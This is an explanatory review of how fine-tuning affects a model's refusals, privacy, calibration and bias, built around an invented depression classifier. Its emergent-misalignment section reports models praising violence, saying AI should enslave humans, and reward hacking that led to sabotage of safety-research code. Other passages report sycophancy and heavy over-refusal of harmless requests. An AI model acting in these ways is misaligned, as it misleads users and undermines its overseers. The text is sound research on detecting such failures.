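Outsiders who test the invented group's hosted model should look for failure modes, meaning specific, repeatable ways it goes wrong. The group expects the model to flag 10% of people who are not depressed, and a single false flag is an ordinary error. But if the model flags almost every post that mentions sleeping tablets, it has a failure mode, which a tester can describe, reproduce and perhaps fix. Misuse, however, does not require a fault in the model. An employer who rejects flagged applicants is misusing it even if every flag is correct.

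Fine-tuning can cause new failures in behaviour that the training data did not cover, so a group that tests only its own task will miss them. The most studied of these failures by far is that a fine-tuned model may stop refusing harmful requests.

### Lost refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known paper to show that harmless training data can weaken these refusals. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got the worst rating.

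| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

A single pass through the data was enough to weaken refusals. Those about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Mixing 500 examples of good refusals into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5's figure to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and using 1,000 examples did no better.

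Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, recommend warning customers that fine-tuning may remove a base model's safeguards. They imagine someone who customises a model for a school app and removes its safeguards without realising. This is less of a risk for the invented group's classifier, unless someone uses its weights as a chatbot, but a group that fine-tunes a model to talk with patients would face it from the first day.

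### Why refusals weaken

The simplest explanation is forgetting, in which new material overwrites old. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested this by training a Llama model on the usual questions paired with the model's own answers. Harmful answers increased far less than after training on the original answers, so the new content seems to cause most of the increase, rather than the training process itself. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that forgetting does not fully explain the loss of safety, because fine-tuning damages the specific internal patterns behind refusals. However, its experiment used harmful training examples, so it is weak evidence about harmless ones.

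According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Once a model has begun to apologise, it will usually go on to refuse. Fine-tuning on helpful answers can therefore undo much of the safety training by changing only how answers begin. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other proposed explanations, including that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, and that models tend to revert towards their original training, which used far more data than the safety training did.

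If refusals depend on so few weights, it is surprising that training on, say, mathematics disturbs them at all. A change in a random direction, among billions of possible ones, should almost always miss. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical answer. In their theory, fine-tuning starts out by avoiding the sensitive directions, but its path curves towards them. After a short training time *t*, the drift in those directions is at least proportional to γ*t*², where γ measures the strength of the curve. The damage grows with the square of the drift, multiplied by a sensitivity λ:

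damage ∝ λ(γ*t*²)² = λγ²*t*⁴

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why refusals seem to collapse suddenly. The result covers only early training and, in its simplest form, assumes that the original model meets its safety goals perfectly, which no real model does.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared several explanations on newer models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, either by changing all the weights or by training an adapter. They measured harmful answers and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

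| Model and method | Harmful answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

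Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hurts safety much more than general ability. The Llama results are doubtful evidence for this, because a model that scores 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%, has practically stopped working. Qwen is better evidence, because its MMLU score fell by less than five points after fine-tuning on 100 examples, while its harmful answers rose more than eightfold.

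According to an earlier theory, fine-tuning damages a model's safety because a few harmless examples happen to change the weights in ways that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues used one published method to pick the 100 examples with the least conflict. After fine-tuning on them, the original Llama model still gave harmful answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Conflict therefore affects how bad the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

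Their explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request, but a stronger tendency to comply overrides the refusal. The best evidence is that after training on 100 harmless examples, just ten examples of refusing brought harmful answers back to 0%. Ten examples are hardly enough to teach a model from scratch what to refuse.

Two of their other results are less convincing. Forcing answers to begin with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama, but almost any model would continue an apology with a refusal. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into the damaged model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing, but that layer directly determines the next token, so the copy would have worked wherever the damage was.

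Training a small adapter on a little data did not measurably weaken refusals in the original models. With more data, this protection mostly disappeared in Llama but mostly held in Qwen.

### Unstable safety scores

Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores can change for trivial reasons. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with adapters, repeated each run with five random seeds (numbers that set, for example, the order of the training examples), and saved 150 versions. They tested each version on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and counted how many it fulfilled.

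Every combination of model and dataset became substantially less safe. But Llama after four passes through Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. The same saved version could also refuse a request for racist abuse on one attempt and comply on the next. A laboratory that trains and tests only once could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a new safety method.

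Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the raw versions, which have had little training in answering or refusing requests. If they used those versions, part of the safety loss they measured came from the models learning to follow instructions rather than losing their refusals.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the model's harmfulness scores fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, so this result is better evidence about the service than about what fine-tuning does to the weights.

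A later study from the same Canadian institute reached a less alarming conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings as a real developer would, by how well the model performs its new task. They trained adapters for four instruction-tuned models and asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe text, classified the answers. The table shows the share of answers classified as unsafe for the version of each model that performed best at its task.

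| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Science, multiple choice | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Most of the changes are small, and Qwen 4B, which started out worst, usually improved. The two big increases are largely due to a measurement error. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered unsafe questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a different failure from giving unsafe answers.

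The choice of test can reverse a result. After training on school mathematics, Llama 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of questions. Fraser and colleagues' judge counted fulfilled requests, which gives higher figures than checking for harmful content, because a model can comply with a bad request without writing anything dangerous.

A change in a model's punctuation can distort measurements of how often it refuses. The first version of *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* reported that legal training had destroyed Llama 3.2 1B's safeguards, with failures to refuse rising from 13% to 70%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't", but the model had begun to write them with a curly apostrophe, so the program missed them. After the correction, failures rose from 8.5% to 10.2%.

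### Medical, legal and financial models

The corrected version of that study is useful because it tested models trained on specialist data instead of general instructions. Three small models were given adapter training on healthcare, law or finance. TinyLlama had refused none of the 200 harmful requests before this training, so its refusal rate could not fall. In the other two models, failures to refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The worst case was Gemma 2 2B after healthcare training, where the failure rate rose from 1.5% to 11.8%.

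Attempts to protect the models mostly failed, and one made things worse. Adding conversations from a public safety dataset to the training raised the rate of failures to refuse by 9.6 points on average. For Gemma trained on finance, the failure rates across three random seeds were 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. Despite the dataset's label, most of the added conversations show an assistant helping rather than refusing, so the models probably learned to help.

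*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as one to ignore an emergency alarm. Another model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

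The medical version did better in seven of the 14 pairs. On average it broke the principles 3.4 points less often, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.451). But the results differed consistently between developers. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 were less safe, although all of them start from Llama 3 or 3.1. The base model therefore cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from the developers' data or training methods. Size may also matter, since the 4-billion-weight MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart and the 27-billion-weight version was safer.

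Nakao and Takemoto also tried adding a short reminder to behave responsibly. It made the least safe models only slightly safer, and it made the smaller MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Those refusals are failures too, because a patient may need the robot to do something as simple as fetch water.

### Fine-tuned models that people have published

Models fine-tuned in laboratory experiments may not resemble the ones people upload. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public models before applying their proposed safety patch. They used 15 public tests to compare eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B with the instruction-tuned originals.

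| Average loss compared with the original | Llama relatives | Qwen relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 4.9 points | None (0.7-point gain) |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | None (2.6-point gain) | 20.1 points |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 points | 9.2 points |

Two models account for most of the Llama group's safety loss, and without them the average loss is about 1.3 points. One of the two is Meta's base Llama 3.2 1B, which is not a fine-tuned version of the instruction-tuned model. The sample also includes models whose makers removed refusals on purpose, and Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, so the averages do not represent the models on Hugging Face as a whole.

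A safety score alone can mislead. In the Qwen group, one model trained to operate other software gained 18.5 points on safety but became 29.7 points worse at accepting harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to refuse more requests of every kind.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Fine-tuning greatly reduces refusals mainly when researchers change all the weights or train on general instructions. With adapters and specialist data, the change is usually small, but the exceptions are hard to predict from the base model or the subject.

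### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This differs from a loss of refusals, because the model can produce harmful answers without being asked for them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. When asked open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised violence or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and the original model never did.

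In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore seems to come less from the code itself than from what it implies about the assistant, which in the main experiment was harming its users without telling them.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, one of them with only half a billion weights. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice made up to 40% of the models' answers misaligned. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect can also arise without a dataset of bad answers. At Anthropic, their model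 learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely, including by sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, which fits the earlier control experiment.

The percentages in these findings depend on the questions asked, and some come from question sets chosen because they bring out the effect. The training data was also consistently bad, whereas an ordinary medical dataset has occasional mistakes. The damage can be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restored good behaviour with a few hundred good examples. The invented group has little to fear from a few wrong labels, though it would have more reason to worry if it had trained a counselling chatbot on unchecked advice from an internet forum.

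### Memorised records and other privacy failures

A fine-tuned model can reproduce parts of its training data word for word. This matters more for a specialised dataset than for a general one, because the specialised one may be almost entirely private text. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, healthcare reviews and emails, and extracted personal details from the models. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, reduced the leakage, but about 3% of the personal details still leaked.

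Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. People who post the same plea for help on several forums are therefore at greater risk of having a model reproduce it, so the invented group should remove duplicates.

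The group can also reduce the risk by adjusting the weights only for errors in the answer, which many fine-tuning programs allow. The model then learns to predict "yes" or "no" after a post, but gets no direct practice in predicting the words of the post. Training on every token would teach the model to write the authors' posts.

Even a model that never repeats its training text can reveal whose writing was in it. A model's predictions are often more confident on examples it was trained on, so someone who already has a person's post can test whether the group used it. If all the group's positive examples came from a depression support forum, evidence that the post was used would suggest that the person had written there.

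A model can also fail to protect information it receives after training. In one instruction, Nakao and Takemoto told the robot to show a patient's health records on the television in the room. A model that obeys ignores the setting in which the patient shared the information, even though it has memorised nothing. Fraser and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning models to reason at greater length increased both privacy and safety risks. Removing names from the training data would not prevent such disclosures, because the private details come from the user or connected records.

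### Confidence outside the domain

Given a cake recipe, song lyrics or a post in a language missing from its training data, the invented model will still answer yes or no. It may also report a high probability, because training has pushed nearly all the probability onto those two words. A score of 90% then means only that the model rated "yes" as more likely than "no". The Qwen models that answered everything with a single letter had the same fault, but more visibly.

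Fine-tuning can also encourage a model to state things it does not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model on questions and answers, varying how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. A likely reason is that each new fact trains the model to answer confidently without knowledge to support the answer.

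The study of small models used TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test on which GPT-4chan beat its base model. Gemma's score fell from 0.53 to about 0.46 after healthcare training, while Llama's rose by about 0.02 after legal or financial training. The study calls this score "factual calibration", but the score measures how much probability a model gives to true answers, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Gemma's drop is good evidence that healthcare training made it less truthful on general questions, but only indirect evidence of overconfidence.

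### Advice to people in distress

People who use a mental health chatbot are more likely than most to be in danger, and some will believe whatever it tells them. Developers want such a chatbot to sound kind. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to give warmer answers. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their mistakes included wrong medical advice. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed these problems.

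Refusal tests are a poor guide here because most of them treat a refusal as the safe answer. A person who writes that they feel hopeless needs a reply and perhaps the number of a crisis line, but a model like the over-cautious Qwen relatives might turn them away. A model with weakened refusals might answer a question about methods of self-harm when it should have offered support.

A classifier can also do harm if someone uses it for conversation. Suppose a developer uses the hypothetical depression model as a chatbot, and a user asks whether anybody would miss them. If the model outputs "no", the user could take it as an answer, even though an automatic judge might mark it as meaningless, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues reasonably do with stray letters.

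## What counts as harmful bias and how fine-tuning changes it

Harmful bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups that leaves some of them worse off. A model can do well on average and still fail one group badly. If the invented model missed depression mostly in posts by speakers of one dialect, and those speakers wrote few of the test posts, its overall score would hardly change.

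### Kinds of harmful bias

| Kind | What happens | Example with the invented depression model |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates | The model makes more mistakes about one group | It misses 20% of depressed women and 40% of depressed men |
| Unequal treatment of identical cases | The answer changes when only the stated group changes | It flags a post if the profile mentions a mosque, but not if it mentions a church |
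| Stereotyped or demeaning text | The model describes a group in a prejudiced way | Someone uses it as a chatbot, and it calls older patients confused |
| Poor service to a dialect or language | The model understands some speakers less well | It reads a slang word for "tired" as a sign of despair |

Unequal flag rates alone do not establish any of these, because an accurate model will flag more members of a group in which depression is more common. To tell bias from a difference in prevalence, testers have to compare people whose true condition is the same, for example by checking whether the model misses a larger share of depressed people in one group than in the other.

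### Why the measures conflict

Three measures describe how well a flag works:

false-negative rate (FNR) = depressed people missed / all depressed people

false-positive rate (FPR) = people wrongly flagged / all people without depression

positive predictive value (PPV) = depressed people flagged / all people flagged

Suppose the invented model keeps its usual error rates, an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%, in two groups. Group A is like the population in the earlier calculation, with 5% depressed, but in group B the figure is 15%. For 1,000 people in each group:

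| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 50 | 150 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Missed | 10 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 85 |
| PPV | 40/135 ≈ 30% | 120/205 ≈ 59% |

A flag is therefore right about twice as often in group B, although the model is equally good at recognising depression in both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these measures, where *p* is the prevalence:

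FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If *p* differs between two groups, at least one of the other three terms must differ too, unless the model's flags are all correct or all wrong. Raising group A's PPV to 59% without missing more people would require cutting its FPR to about 3%. People without depression would then be more than three times as likely to be falsely flagged in group B as in group A.

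*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for models that give a probability instead of a yes or a no. It set three requirements. A score of, say, 30% must mean a 30% chance in both groups, people who have the condition must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not have it. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The proof does not depend on how the score is calculated, so it also applies to scores that people assign using their own judgement.

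### Which measure should be equal

This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of the records of 6,150 defendants supports both statements. In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made unequal error rates unavoidable.

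There are good arguments for each measure. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if a score means different things in different groups, decision-makers have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. But a defendant who will not reoffend cares most about the risk of getting a harsher penalty anyway. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a fixed extra penalty, the difference between groups in the average penalty for such defendants is proportional to the difference in FPR. In other programmes, a high score brings help rather than a penalty.

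The best metric therefore depends on how the flags are used. If an employer rejects everyone the hypothetical model flags, FPR matters most, because it is the chance that a healthy applicant is rejected. If a charity offers help to those flagged, FNR matters more, because it is the share of depressed people who get no help. A clinician deciding how seriously to take one patient's flag needs the PPV for that patient's group.

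Some bias tests do not account for who is actually depressed. One is "disparate impact", which *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes as comparing outcomes for a disadvantaged group with those for an advantaged one, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 treated as acceptable. In the invented example, 79.5% of group B and 86.5% of group A are not flagged, a ratio of 0.92, which passes. The same results fail if the tester instead compares the shares who are flagged, 20.5% and 13.5%, because that ratio is 1.52.

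### Where bias enters

All the measures except disparate impact require knowing who is really depressed, but the labels may be biased. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that clinicians diagnose depression more often in women than in men with identical symptoms. A model trained on diagnoses can learn this pattern, and a test that treats those diagnoses as correct will not detect it.

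Biased labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose half of the depressed people in group A have no diagnosis, so the true prevalence is 10% instead of the recorded 5%. If the model still catches 80% of all depressed people and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 170 people in 1,000, and 80 of those flags are right. Only 40 match a recorded diagnosis, so the positive predictive value (PPV) appears to be 24% when it is really 47%.

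Bias can also come from the base model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. Developers then often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in this dialect than for texts in mainstream English.

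A prompt meant to prevent bias can introduce it. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models on medical questions that gave no demographic details. After the researchers added one sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion, every model sometimes invented a race, an age or a social situation for the patient. Most of these additions were harmless, but some changed the recommended answer.

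Finally, the developer chooses the probability above which an input is flagged. A single threshold can produce error rates that differ between groups if the model's scores tend to be higher for one group.

### Changing only the patient's group

The clearest evidence of bias in medicine comes from giving a model the same patient description several times and changing only the patient's stated group. McCalla and colleagues sent 1,152 invented patient descriptions to ten models from five families. Half of the descriptions clearly matched anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder, and half were vague enough to allow other diagnoses. Each description opened by stating the patient's gender, race, age, income and command of English, and whether they lived in a city.

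In the clear cases, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia, whatever the opening passage said. In the ambiguous cases, they did so only 23.6% of the time, and the patient's group made a large difference.

| Diagnosis | Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | Black patients with White patients | 6.09 |
| Major depression | Latine patients with White patients | 9.57 |
| Anorexia | Asian patients with White patients | 2.88 |
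| Anorexia | Women with men | 0.43 |

McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to get a depression diagnosis, but their figure of 6.09 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If the models diagnosed depression in 20% of White patients, that ratio would correspond to about 60% of Black patients, or three times the rate. This is still a very large effect. The ambiguous cases have no single right answer, so the experiment measures unequal treatment, not errors.

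Some differences did not follow familiar stereotypes. Clinicians tend to picture an anorexia patient as a girl, yet the models diagnosed anorexia less often in women, so a tester cannot assume that a model will repeat the usual human bias. The results also suggest that testing only on textbook cases would miss this kind of bias.

In a much larger experiment on emergency medicine, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social group, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. If the invented model has a similar tendency, it might flag an author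 more readily just because their profile says they are gay.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies, 22 of which found bias. That count is a poor guide to how large the bias usually is, because the studies used different models and measures. The direction of bias can also vary with the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen recommended transfer to another facility more often for uninsured patients but rated women as needing less pain medication.

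### Audits of depression detection

In 2024 Rai and colleagues trained models to predict how depressed people were from their Facebook posts. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, reproduces the correlations between predicted and measured depression, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Source of training posts | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
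| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black users' posts did not improve predictions for Black users, so their absence from the training data cannot be the whole explanation. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports that using "I" in posts was associated with depression among White users but not Black users. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that Black users may keep their distress for more private settings because social media is so public. If so, the hypothetical group could collect many more public posts and still not make its model work equally well for everyone.

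Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a small model already trained on mental health text, to detect depression from transcripts of clinical interviews. It identified 71% of depressed White participants, 46% of depressed African American participants and none of the three depressed Hispanic participants. The last result is very weak evidence because the group was so small.

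The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for performing differently across groups. It became more equal by flagging most people as depressed, including most of those who were not. It identified at least 98% of depressed people in every group, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of depressed and non-depressed people classified correctly) was only about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second method, which concentrated on whichever group had the worst results, kept balanced accuracy between 65% and 78%.

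Junias and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning it. Given three examples and an instruction to treat groups fairly, the model identified 76% of the depressed men and 76% of the depressed women. It therefore scored a perfect 1.00 on the study's fairness measure, which compares only these two shares. The study calls this measure "equalized odds", a term that normally covers false alarms too. However, only 36% of the men the model flagged were depressed, compared with 66% of the women. Part of this gap is explained by depression being more common among the women in the study (27% against 19%). The balanced accuracies also imply that the model wrongly flagged about 38% of men without depression, but only 22% of women without it.

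Average accuracy can also hide differences between languages. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-4o to judge the severity of depression in matching English and Chinese posts. Its accuracy was 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese. But it underestimated the severity only in the Chinese version in 43 cases, and only in the English version in 11. A service that used these scores to decide who needed urgent help would overlook Chinese speakers more often.

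### Judging people by dialect

A language model can be biased against speakers of a dialect without being told their race. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues gave models sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives describing the speaker. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), most models associated the African American dialect with traits more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the speaker's race, the models gave more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback widened this gap because it improved the models' statements about race without removing their associations with dialect.

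Abdullah and Orji extended the method to Nigerian English and to judgments about housing, using 260 sentences in four varieties and ten open-weight models. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English, the more prestigious Nigerian variety, did better than the American standard when the models judged prospective tenants, but did worse as the relationship became more personal, as with a neighbour or roommate. Nationality or race alone therefore cannot explain the results. The study's main limits are that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them, and that the tests measured the probabilities of adjectives rather than decisions about housing.

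Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more bias when a model saw tweets in both dialects together than when it judged each alone. Fine-tuning models to treat both versions of a tweet alike reduced the average bias for some traits in separate judgments, but did not consistently reduce it in direct comparisons. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants could therefore see more bias than a test of single applications would predict.

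### Whether bias carries over from the base model

The "bias transfer hypothesis" is that a base model's biases reappear after fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found support for it in image classifiers, even when the fine-tuning data did not contain the bias. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) instead found that bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the final model's bias in two text classification tasks, one of which was identifying people's occupations from online biographies. But changing the associations in that data affected only models that had not been pre-trained. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim, which implies that better fine-tuning data should have improved the pre-trained models too.

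In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) suggest that earlier studies may have missed a connection between bias before and after fine-tuning because they measured the two differently. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure for both. In their test, a model reads a sentence that mentions two occupations and decides which one a pronoun refers to. The bias for an occupation is the difference between how often the model picks it for "he" and how often it picks it for "she".

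In Mistral 7B, the biases of the raw model and its instruction-tuned version had a correlation of 0.99, although their average size fell from 40.9% to 34.1%. In Falcon 40B, the correlation was 0.98, and the average fell only from 30.9% to 29.5%. These correlations show that the pattern of stereotypes survived fine-tuning, but they don't measure changes in its strength, because halving every bias would still give a correlation of 1.

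These results are compatible if the type of fine-tuning matters. General instruction-tuning contains little that would change a model's associations with particular occupations, while thousands of labelled examples for one task teach it a new rule. For the invented group, the labels will probably matter most where there are many examples, and the base model will probably matter most where there are few, as with an uncommon dialect.

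Medical evidence does not yet settle where a fine-tuned model's bias comes from. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, examined ClinicalBERT, a version of the general model BERT trained further on hospital notes. In the notes, "refused" appeared about twice as often for Black patients as for White patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Of 32 significant associations, 21 went in the opposite direction to the notes. Soetan concludes that the model mostly generates its own bias instead of inheriting it from the notes. But if each association were equally likely to go either way, at least 21 of the 32 would go against the notes about one time in 18. The audit also did not test BERT before its medical training, so the associations could have come from the original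 model.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They fine-tuned four models on ordinary conversations and compared 235 resulting versions with the originals on a shortened form of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias.

A typical BBQ question describes a boy and a girl who stay behind after a maths class, then asks who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text gives more information. Accuracy is the share of right answers. For questions without enough information, the bias score is

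(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of definite answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

A score of 0 means no overall preference. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 0.57 on these questions and a bias score of 0.16, so roughly 70% of its definite answers fitted the stereotype.

Accuracy usually fell after fine-tuning. On questions without enough information, a quarter of all the fine-tuned versions lost at least 13 percentage points, and a quarter of the Llama versions lost at least 30. Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. Qwen changed least, and LoRA adapters reduced accuracy less than methods that leave the model unchanged and train an extra piece of input. Accuracy on these questions also fell when the researchers fine-tuned the models on programming examples, which have nothing to do with social groups.

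When the text does not contain the answer, lower accuracy means that a model guesses more often, not necessarily that it favours stereotypes more. Gemma's accuracy fell, for example, but so did its bias score. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy and bias worsened together only for disability and race.

Fine-tuning can reduce one bias while increasing another. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared raw and post-trained models that screened job applications. The post-trained versions were about 1.1 to 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants, but they showed considerably more age bias.

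Fine-tuning a model specifically to reduce bias often works. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports that each of three models improved in all seven categories tested. Bias sometimes also falls as a side effect of fine-tuning for another purpose. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on people's answers in experiments and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted demographic groups by 10.6%.

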